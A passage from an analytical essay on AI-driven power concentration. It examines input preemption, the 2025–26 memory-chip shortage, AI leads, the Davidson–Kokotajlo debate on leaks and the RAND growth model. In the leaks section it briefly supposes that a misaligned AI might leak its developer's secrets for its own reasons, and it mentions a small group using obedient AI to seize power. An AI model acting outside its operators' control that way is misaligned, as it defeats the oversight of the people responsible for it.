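With *M* = 100 and *D* = 40, the condition holds for one asset and fails for two. If competition were so fierce that sharing the market was worth only 10 to each firm, the incumbent would have 90 to protect and could outbid the entrant for each asset at a cost of about 10. It could then profitably buy eight. The profitability of buying up alternative mines or power sites therefore depends on how fierce competition would be, as well as on how many sites there are. A leader that expected AGI to be a winner-takes-all market would have reason to buy many assets, partly because its rivals could not offer much for any of them.

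Excluding an entrant also costs less when the entrant needs more assets. Steven Salop (2021), in *Potential Competition and Antitrust Analysis*, gives an example in which a dominant firm would lose 100 if a rival entered, and the rival would bid up to 40 for access to a distributor. There are three distributors. If the rival needs only one, the dominant firm must pay 41 to each of the three for exclusivity, and the total of 123 is more than it would lose from entry. If the rival needs two, the dominant firm can block it by buying exclusive deals with two distributors for 82. AI developers need chips, memory and electricity all at once, so by the same reasoning a leader could shut out a follower by cornering only one of them, and would choose whichever was cheapest to corner.

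Salop points out that a dominant firm can avoid an auction by signing long-term contracts with suppliers before any rival arrives to bid. Suppliers might prefer a newcomer to succeed, but each may refuse to deal with it for fear that the dominant firm will punish them if the newcomer fails.

Gilbert and Newbery's result suggests how control could outlast the technical lead, as premise 4 claims. According to *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, their thesis was that even a monopolist that is inefficient at research has an incentive to outspend more efficient rivals. A former AI leader could therefore use profits from its existing position to keep buying up new supplies after its models had become ordinary. But Salop notes that total profits can rise when an entrant has far lower costs or a distinctly better product, and then the entrant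 can afford the higher bid.

The result also assumes a single incumbent, which fits AI badly because several companies now lead the field. If OpenAI paid to keep a newcomer out, Google and Anthropic would benefit without paying anything, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

The theory also works best when the asset comes up for sale once. *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) shows that the usual argument fails when units of capacity become available one after another. Keeping an entrant out at one stage changes the cost of keeping it out later, sometimes so much that the incumbent deters entry only at the final stage. Chip plants and power stations open year after year, and an AI leader would have to bid for their output each time.

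In a research race, money buys only a chance of success. A monopolist that already earns high profits has less reason to hurry than a challenger that earns nothing until it succeeds, so the challenger may invest more and win more often. Preemption should therefore work better for mines and power sites, which a company can buy outright, than for discoveries.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from controlling an input even if its rivals stay in business. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for 50 and would like to charge 100. An entrant could make it for 70, so the monopolist has to charge just below 70 to keep the entrant out. If the monopolist raises the entrant's cost to 90 by making a shared input scarcer, it can charge almost 90. If it raises the entrant's cost to 110, it can charge the full 100 without risking entry.

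The tactic also raises the monopolist's own costs, since it usually has to buy the same input. It is profitable if the monopolist makes the input itself or signed a contract before the price went up. American courts have dealt with several versions of this tactic. In one case that Salop cites, McWane, the dominant seller of certain pipe fittings, used exclusive deals with distributors to raise the costs of two new competitors and limit their sales.

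An AI company could raise its rivals' costs without trying to. If it orders enough chips and electricity for its own use, their prices go up for everyone. A regulator would find no anticompetitive intent, because the company was only buying what it needed.

*Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models identical firms that compete first for production capacity and then for customers. The firms end up with equal amounts of capacity and use all of it when it is very scarce. When capacity is more plentiful, one firm hoards it, buying far more than the others and leaving part of it idle to keep the price of the finished product high. Adding capacity can even reduce total output if it moves the industry from equal shares to hoarding by one firm.

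Eső and his co-authors give examples of hoarding. De Beers bought up uncut diamonds to support the price of cut ones. Large petrol companies in Britain bought filling stations and filled the underground tanks with concrete. If their model is a fair guide to AI, the danger of hoarding is greatest after a shortage has eased, when capacity is cheap and attention has moved elsewhere.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

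Memory chips are a current test of these ideas. Every computer needs DRAM, the memory that holds data while a processor uses it, and AI accelerators need a faster, stacked form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, control nearly 92% of the DRAM market, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *DRAM Deficit*. All three moved production towards HBM as orders from AI data centres grew, which left less ordinary memory for phones and laptops.

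By October 2025 SK Hynix had sold all the chips it would make in 2026, and Samsung had found customers for its 2026 high-bandwidth memory (HBM). "Everyone is begging for supply," one person said in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). New factories for conventional memory would not open until 2027 or 2028.

TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Reportedly Shift to Short-Term, Post-Settlement Deals* (2026) reported that in February 2026 memory makers were reluctant to sign long-term agreements and preferred short contracts, some of which let them adjust the price afterwards to match the market. Sellers have little reason to fix prices that are rising fast. By the end of March, the memory makers were accepting longer deals on terms that suited them. TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* (2026) describes contracts with advance payments and minimum prices, under which North American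 cloud companies got priority over Chinese companies and consumer-electronics brands. Micron discussed five-year agreements with several customers, according to the trade publication Bits&Chips.

By the summer, buyers had reserved a large part of future output. The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026) gives these figures:

| Supplier | Long-term agreements by August 2026 | Size |
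|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Five large data-centre customers signed, five other AI customers close to signing | 60–70% of medium- to long-term memory capacity once complete |
| SK Hynix | About 10 customers, with more in talks | Not disclosed |
| Micron | 16 customers | $22 billion in commitments, including $18 billion in cash |
| Nanya | Not disclosed | About half of production capacity |

These deals mostly shut out makers of phones and computers, especially smaller or Chinese ones, rather than the leading AI companies' direct rivals. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the research firm IDC expected shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% that year. No single AI company cornered the supply. Samsung alone was dealing with ten large customers and had good reason to keep them all, because a supplier with one customer loses its bargaining power.

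Smaller AI developers may have suffered more than these figures show. A company that can't pay in advance can't get a long-term contract, however good its models are, so it has to buy memory at the market price or rent computing power from someone who has a contract. This clearly raises costs for the large buyers' rivals, though nothing suggests that the large buyers planned it.

Much of the gain went to the companies that owned the scarce factories. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. To profit from preemption, a buyer has to get the asset before the seller learns what it is worth. The AI companies mostly failed to do that because they were visibly competing for the same chips at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this problem in their scenario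 by assuming that the leader recognises a resource's value before others do. A leader with much better AI might do that with an overlooked mineral, but probably couldn't with an input that the whole industry is already short of.

### When the early builders go bankrupt

Early investment can ruin the investor and still lead to concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railroads and warns that a similar bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

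The American railroads are an example of claiming scarce assets early. In 1862 and 1864 Congress granted two corporations land and bonds to build a line across the continent. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that experienced railroad operators in the east could see the line would never pay for itself because there wasn't enough traffic, and that Congress had to double the subsidies in 1864 to get construction going. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) recounts how the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 set off a crash that bankrupted more than 100 railroads and began a five-year depression.

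If AI followed the same course, moving first would be a disadvantage for most of the companies that did it. Those that had signed memory contracts with minimum prices would do especially badly, since they would have to keep paying those prices during a glut. The winners would be companies with cash left after the crash, which could buy data centres and power connections for much less than they had cost to build. Power would still be concentrated, but cash reserves would matter more than foresight or superior AI.

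The buyers might not be AI companies. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares the AI boom with the telecoms industry's fibre-optic bust of the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy the cheap assets. An electricity company that owned former AI data centres would probably rent them to anyone who paid, including followers, in which case the crash would widen access to compute.

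The railroad comparison also has weak points. Track lasts for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so a buyer of bankrupt data centres would get more lasting value from the buildings and grid connections. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out that railroads found it hard to take over the farms they served, because farming needed different expertise and capital, and that regulators stopped them from extending their dominance. An AI company can move into its customers' businesses more easily, because the model it sells to programmers or lawyers can already do part of their work.

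Governments have reversed this kind of consolidation before. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion. Regional monopolies took its place, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the remaining utility combinations.

### How long AI leads last

The leading AI companies have stayed close together in capability. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives a more exact estimate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equalled roughly four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch reported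 that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and an actor planning to exploit a lead would have good reason to hide it.

The gap between the United States and China is wider but still a matter of months. It is closely tied to the gap between closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Once an open-weight model matches a closed model's abilities, anyone with enough chips to run the open-weight model can soon have those abilities too, and nobody can effectively take back the published weights.

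A leader with a four-month lead could sign contracts for physical resources in that time, but it couldn't open a mine or a chip plant. Some contracts would far outlast the lead. A company that won a five-year supply agreement during those four months would still have the supply four and a half years after its rivals caught up, though the agreement would help it only while the shortage lasted.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is one reason leads are short. Lieberman and Montgomery would call this free-riding, because the leader pays for the expensive experiments and the follower gets the results for the price of a subscription. The follower still needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips for training, and it can't begin until the leader's model is on sale. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay a short distance behind, but isn't enough by itself to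 overtake the leader.

A leader can prevent this copying, known as distillation, by keeping its best model for internal use, but it then loses the income from selling access. Doing so is more attractive if the model is more valuable for research than as a product. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally and having an outside party check that they do. Her main aim is to prevent a company from becoming more powerful than the government, but the rule would also keep distillation possible.

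### Would leaks dry up?

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson suggested that preventing the spread of technology would take a large, coordinated effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in reply that today's short leads are a poor guide to what will happen once AI systems do the research.

Kokotajlo replies that spies, departing employees and engineers who take apart a competitor's product all work at a human pace. If a country's AI systems made progress 100 times faster than normal, its secrets would not automatically leak 100 times faster. A six-month lead would then be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and by the time a follower had copied a product, the leader would have replaced it with something much better.

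He adds that leaks would become rarer. AI systems would do the most sensitive work, so eventually no humans would understand it, and a foreign government can't place a human spy in a workforce of AI systems. He expects the leader could easily stop its AIs from leaking and defend itself better against cyberattacks.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted that they account for much of the spread of technology. He thought selling products and publishing results mattered more, and that companies would still have a strong financial reason to sell abroad. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since people copying a product can work from the finished version.

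The two disagreed because Davidson had imagined followers with AI almost as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had imagined human engineers trying to copy the work of superhuman machines. If the follower's AI is six months behind, the outcome depends on how much AI improves in six months. Using the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo estimated that the leader's research could be about 100 times faster than the follower's. Davidson accepted that in that case the follower might well be too slow to catch up. Cotra makes the same point about companies, arguing that a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in ability when AI greatly accelerates AI research.

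Kokotajlo's case is strongest for know-how that exists only inside the leader's computers. It is weaker if the leader does not fully control its AI systems, because a misaligned AI might pass on secrets for its own reasons. His estimate of the follower's disadvantage also comes from a scenario, not measurement. The gaps measured between leaders and followers in 2026 are still only months, even though AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

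A lead of months could still become decisive if progress accelerated sharply, but Davidson pointed out that the lead would also have to last. Once software improvements began to run out, followers would obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then took many more years, the followers would have time to compete for the resources. Kokotajlo expects the software improvements and the construction to overlap, so that the leader already owns more than half of the productive economy by the time the followers have comparable AI.

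## When a lead grows instead of shrinking

Kokotajlo forecast that the leader would own more than half of the productive economy. This matters because, under certain assumptions, an economy that passes the halfway mark can keep widening its lead. Davidson set out those assumptions in August 2025, in the Forethought essay that Kokotajlo was answering. In February 2026, RAND published a model by the economist Tobias Sytsma in which a head start of a few months can be enough for the lead to keep growing. Neither Davidson nor Sytsma assumes that the leader uses force.

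### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

National economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. While two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays fixed, so an American economy eight times as large as Britain's remains eight times as large.

Davidson argues that AGI could end this stability by letting countries turn output into labour. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend part of its output on more of them. They produce more output, which pays for more workers, and the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. He represents this with a simple equation:

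*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

In this equation, *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time, and the growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size. If *k* is 0.01 and *t* is in years, a leader of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and a follower of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Leader's size | Follower's size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
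| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 45 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| 49 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |

Under this equation, the leader's size would become infinite in year 50, which is impossible. The equation must stop applying before then, as limits on resources or technology slow growth.

The follower reaches size 2, where the leader began, in year 50, so it is always exactly 50 years behind on the same path. The difference in size still keeps growing because the leader gains more each year than it did the year before. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology could eventually double both AI labour and physical infrastructure in weeks.

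In this simplified version, both countries get AGI at the same time, and neither trades with or copies the other. The larger economy wins even if the smaller one has slightly better AI.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every other country formed a trading bloc, that bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow such a bloc on its own.

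Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot literally grow eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach 73% (a ratio of 8:3 instead of 1:3). China could also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

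Britain is a mixed precedent, however. Its dominance in machinery eroded despite active efforts to prevent the technology from spreading, as RAND points out.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If each side's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. That country might also use the threat of a break to win a trade deal that let it outgrow the others, or it could reduce its dependence gradually without its output ever falling.

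This reply depends on both sides suffering about equally. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. If a break cuts American output by two-thirds and foreign output by only one-third, American output falls from 60 to 20 and foreign output from 40 to about 27, so the United States loses its majority. A break could hurt the United States more because the rest of the world holds several of the tightest chokepoints, including EUV lithography and rare-earth refining. But it could also hurt other countries more, because they would lose access to American AI.

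Davidson adds that the sacrifice could be brief. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that gives up half its output is back where it started a year later. Once growth is very fast, a break in trade would therefore seem to set the leader back only briefly. The setback would be much longer in the early years, when the leader still relies on foreign suppliers and its economy doubles slowly.

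### Copying the leader

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks that even a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. The graph showed how the model's performance rose with the computation it used to answer a question.

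A government that wanted to stop this would have to forbid many profitable sales. Its economy would be smaller than it could have been, in return for a larger share of the world's future output. American companies would resist because they compete with one another for foreign customers and could lose those customers to Chinese suppliers. Many Americans would also object to impoverishing other democracies so that their own country could dominate.

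Where AI is used also matters. AGI would give the leader abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories on how to build advanced robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the instructions, the German owners might keep most of the profit.

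An American company with no rivals could charge much more. Davidson leaves open whether American firms could use their profits to buy most of the world's factories. He also asks whether they could tell their AI systems not to help foreign companies copy a technology. If they could, the factories might stay in Germany without bringing German engineers much closer to the frontier.

He sees two likely ways for a leader to make the necessary effort. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to block trades that spread technology. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian states by extending their existing controls on AI chips, or a bloc led by China might do the same to them.

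Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it held more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, stayed tightly coordinated and worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether that spread would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output. Even a 90% share would shrink once the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up, unless the leader had taken new resources by then, especially in space.

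These conditions make the peaceful route to dominance less peaceful than it first appears. If organising the effort takes a coup, a small group has already concentrated power at home before economic growth concentrates it internationally. If it takes an alliance, no single member dominates at first, and the members have to keep agreeing on whom to exclude.

### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's equation treats an economy as a single quantity. Sytsma splits the lead into three gaps between a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc:

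- Technology (Δ*x*) is how productive each side's methods and AI systems are.
- Deployment (Δ*z*) is how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware (Δ*h*) is how much capacity each side has for running AI.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. Zero means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Three equations describe how quickly each gap changes:

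dΔ*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λx*Δ*x* + *β* min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

dΔ*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λz*Δ*z* − *τ* max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

dΔ*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λh*Δ*h*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *λx* | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λh* | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
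| *β* | Improvement in technology from using it | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | Extra deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | Extra hardware from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Temporary head starts | 0 to 1 |

In the first equation, the technology gap widens when the leader learns from running more AI than the follower. The leader learns only from AI it runs, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. The technology gap also changes in proportion to its own size, through the term *λx*. A negative *λ* means the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 half the gap disappears in about five years. A positive *λ* means better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, as in an intelligence explosion.

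In the second equation, deployment grows with better technology and shrinks as the follower adopts the same tools. The last term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

In the third equation, the side with more income builds hardware faster, while copying and rival investment reduce its advantage. The income gap, Δ*y*, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors move quickly, capital follows productivity and the income gap is Δ*x* + Δ*z*, or Δ*x* + Δ*h* when hardware is short.

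The head starts *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the remaining terms keep widening its lead after that, even if it is still only slightly ahead.

### Two loops that can widen a lead

The lead can grow even if technology spreads to the follower and *λx* is negative. One way is a "development flywheel", in which better AI leads people to use it more, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. When there is plenty of hardware, the lead widens if

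*βρ* > *λxλz*

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of copying and catch-up. A technology gap of 1 would by itself sustain a deployment gap of *ρ*/|*λz*|, which would in turn sustain a technology gap of *βρ*/(*λxλz*). If that second technology gap is above 1, the gap grows with every trip round the loop.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for different possible futures. In the "scaling wall", early advantages fade fast and people learn little from using AI. In the "development flywheel", advantages also fade fast, but the loop between use and improvement is very strong.

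| Case | *β* | *ρ* | *λx* | *λz* | *βρ* | *λxλz* | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | No |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Yes |

In the scaling wall case, the feedback loop has less than a tenth of the strength needed for a lead to grow, so the two sides return to equality. In the flywheel case, the loop is about 20 times as strong as catch-up.

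A shortage of hardware would interrupt that loop, since a leader learns nothing from AI it cannot run. But the shortage opens a second route, which Sytsma calls a hardware-reinvestment moat. The leader spends its higher income on hardware, uses it to run more AI, improves its technology and earns still more. With fast-moving capital, this loop widens the lead if

*βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*)

In the flywheel case, *μ* = 0.1 and *λh* = −0.2. The left side of the condition is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the right side is −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02, so the lead keeps widening when hardware runs short. This *μ* is the highest in the simulations and corresponds to putting an extra 10% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, as in a wartime mobilisation. With the other values unchanged, the condition holds only if *μ* is above about 0.036, or 3.6% of GDP. The lowest value Sytsma uses, 0.3%, reflects the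 world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 and is far below that threshold. He also cites a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that AI investment would approach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be a few per cent of GDP for a large economy.

Slow investment delays either loop but cannot stop it. If capital takes years to follow productivity, the income gap opens later, and the follower has more time to respond.

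The hardware loop is the part of the model most relevant to strategic resources, but it leaves out preemption. In the model, the leader builds more than the follower without taking chips the follower would have bought or raising their price. A leader that also outbid the follower for scarce supplies could widen its lead faster than the model implies, but some of its money would go to the suppliers. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of what it invests in them. Much of that spending becomes income for foreign chipmakers. A leading bloc that includes those chipmakers would keep the money, while a country leading on its own would lose it to them.

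### What the simulations produced

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random. He ran the model 4,000 times, divided among eight combinations of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of investment. Each run covered 20 years, and he counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader investing 10% of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire annual income on it. To reach that ratio from equal incomes in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

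| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
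| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Overall, the two sides converged in about 21% of the runs, and the leader reached a 100-fold advantage in about 51%. In the remaining 28% the lead was widening, but after 20 years the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. A gap of that size exists between many countries today and gives neither side control of the other.

The length of the head start had little effect on how often the two sides converged. It did affect how far apart they were when the feedback became dominant, and therefore how many runs reached the 100-fold mark in time. Even with a three-month head start, 39% to 46% of runs did so.

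Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the pure flywheel drove the remaining two. According to RAND, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

The flywheel was rare because hardware ran short, not because learning was weak. With *β*, *ρ* and *λz* at the middle of their ranges and *λx* halfway between −0.30 and zero, *βρ* is 0.25 and *λxλz* is 0.034, so the flywheel condition holds easily. The hardware condition narrowly fails at these values because its left side is about 0.026 and its right side is about 0.028. As AI use spreads in a typical run, the leader runs out of hardware, and the outcome then depends on how much of its income it can turn into new capacity.

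### Why half of the runs does not mean a 50% chance

The most important parameter in the model is *λx*, which determines whether a technology gap is self-reinforcing. Sytsma drew its value uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight are positive and assume some form of intelligence explosion before the simulation starts. Any positive value also makes the lead widen, whatever the other parameters are, because no value in the chosen ranges for deployment and hardware could stabilise it.

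About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *λx*, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5%). Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought there was a 10% chance of self-reinforcing technology would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself the product of several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software has been doubling its efficiency every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. He supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that half of software progress improves the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap after copying:

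0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.50. If only a tenth of the extra speed survived copying, the limit would be about 0.21.

Between 40% and 60% of runs reached the threshold, but 96% of those contain self-reinforcing technology, which Sytsma himself describes as having no historical precedent. This makes it hard to accept RAND's claim that the runs show "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The results better support the finding that dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible in the model but uncommon. Even this depends on *β* and *ρ*, the strengths of the learning loop. Sytsma had no empirical estimates for them, so he used every value from zero to one.

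### Can the follower respond in time?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds only once the leader's income is five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

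| Response, at its strongest | 100-fold gap prevented, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap prevented, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked much better against hardware reinvestment because it weakened several links of that loop at once. It prevented 67.5% of these gaps at medium strength and 30.1% at its weakest, though these percentages come from only about 80 runs. When the strongest denial failed to prevent a gap driven by self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average.

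The policy is weak in those runs partly because of how Sytsma defined it. The strongest version lowers *λx* by 0.06, which leaves most positive values well above zero. A policy that stopped the leader from automating any of its research would lower *λx* far more, but Sytsma did not test one.

Acting earlier helped more in some cases than in others. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the gaps driven by self-reinforcing technology if the follower started early. Against hardware reinvestment, the strongest denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and only weaker denial became much less effective when delayed.

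To carry out full-stack denial, a follower or its allies would also need to control something the leader could not replace. China's rare-earth controls show that a country behind in AI can hold such a chokepoint. A follower without one would have to rely on the much weaker effects of containment or on building up its own economy, which neither policy includes.

### What the model leaves out

RAND warns against reading the simulations as forecasts. The model has two blocs that don't trade goods or services with each other, and it leaves out third parties, alliances, changes of government and military action. It treats chips, data centres and power as one kind of hardware, so a leader cannot have plenty of chips but too little electricity. It also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want.

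Another assumption is that AI can replace human workers in every task. Sytsma worked out a version in which people still contribute something AI cannot. A large economic gap could still open, but it would usually take longer, because extra AI adds less output while human work remains important.

The model also holds its parameters constant throughout each run, which probably exaggerates the largest gaps. When one of the loops dominates, the logarithm of the leader's advantage grows exponentially. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, this logarithm doubles about every four and a half years, so a tenfold income gap becomes 100-fold and then 10,000-fold. Real followers would have more to gain from copying as they fell further behind. Sytsma notes that if catch-up strengthened with the size of the gap, some leads that grow without limit in his model would level off at a very large size.

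He does not claim that a decisive economic advantage is permanent or that it gives the leader power to coerce anyone. The model is evidence that a lead could last, but supporters of premise 4 need separate reasons to think it could never end.

### If growth does not accelerate

Both arguments require the leader's economy to grow much faster than any large economy has grown for a sustained period, and most economists do not expect this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for annual American growth was 2.5%. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do almost any factory job. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with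 an uncertainty range of 1% to 7%.

AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, but that may not have changed many minds about economic growth. In the working paper behind the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The economists' reasons for caution included slow adoption, ageing populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

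Benjamin Moll has bet against growth of 15%, though he has high expectations for AI itself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require five conditions to hold together. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and firms would have to find buyers and invest. AI-driven cyberattacks would also have to do little damage, and automated research would have to speed up technology dramatically.

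Davidson's leader needs its output to double about every two years, which is growth of roughly 41% a year. Even at 4.7% a year, which would be a remarkable boom, an economy takes 15 years to double.

The most precise version of the economists' case concerns "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential and cannot easily replace one another. Suppose an economy has two tasks and combines them like this:

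*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

If people and machines each complete one unit of their task, total output is 0.5. If the machines become 100 times as productive and people do not, output rises to 0.99. Infinitely productive machines would raise it only to 1. Growth can explode only after machines take over the last human task.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make its dangers arrive sooner, since damage to a single link can do a lot of harm. A leader in AI might therefore be able to disrupt its rivals' economies, for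 example by hacking their banks, long before it could outgrow them.

Other economists find much faster growth from a similar starting point. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops combined are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

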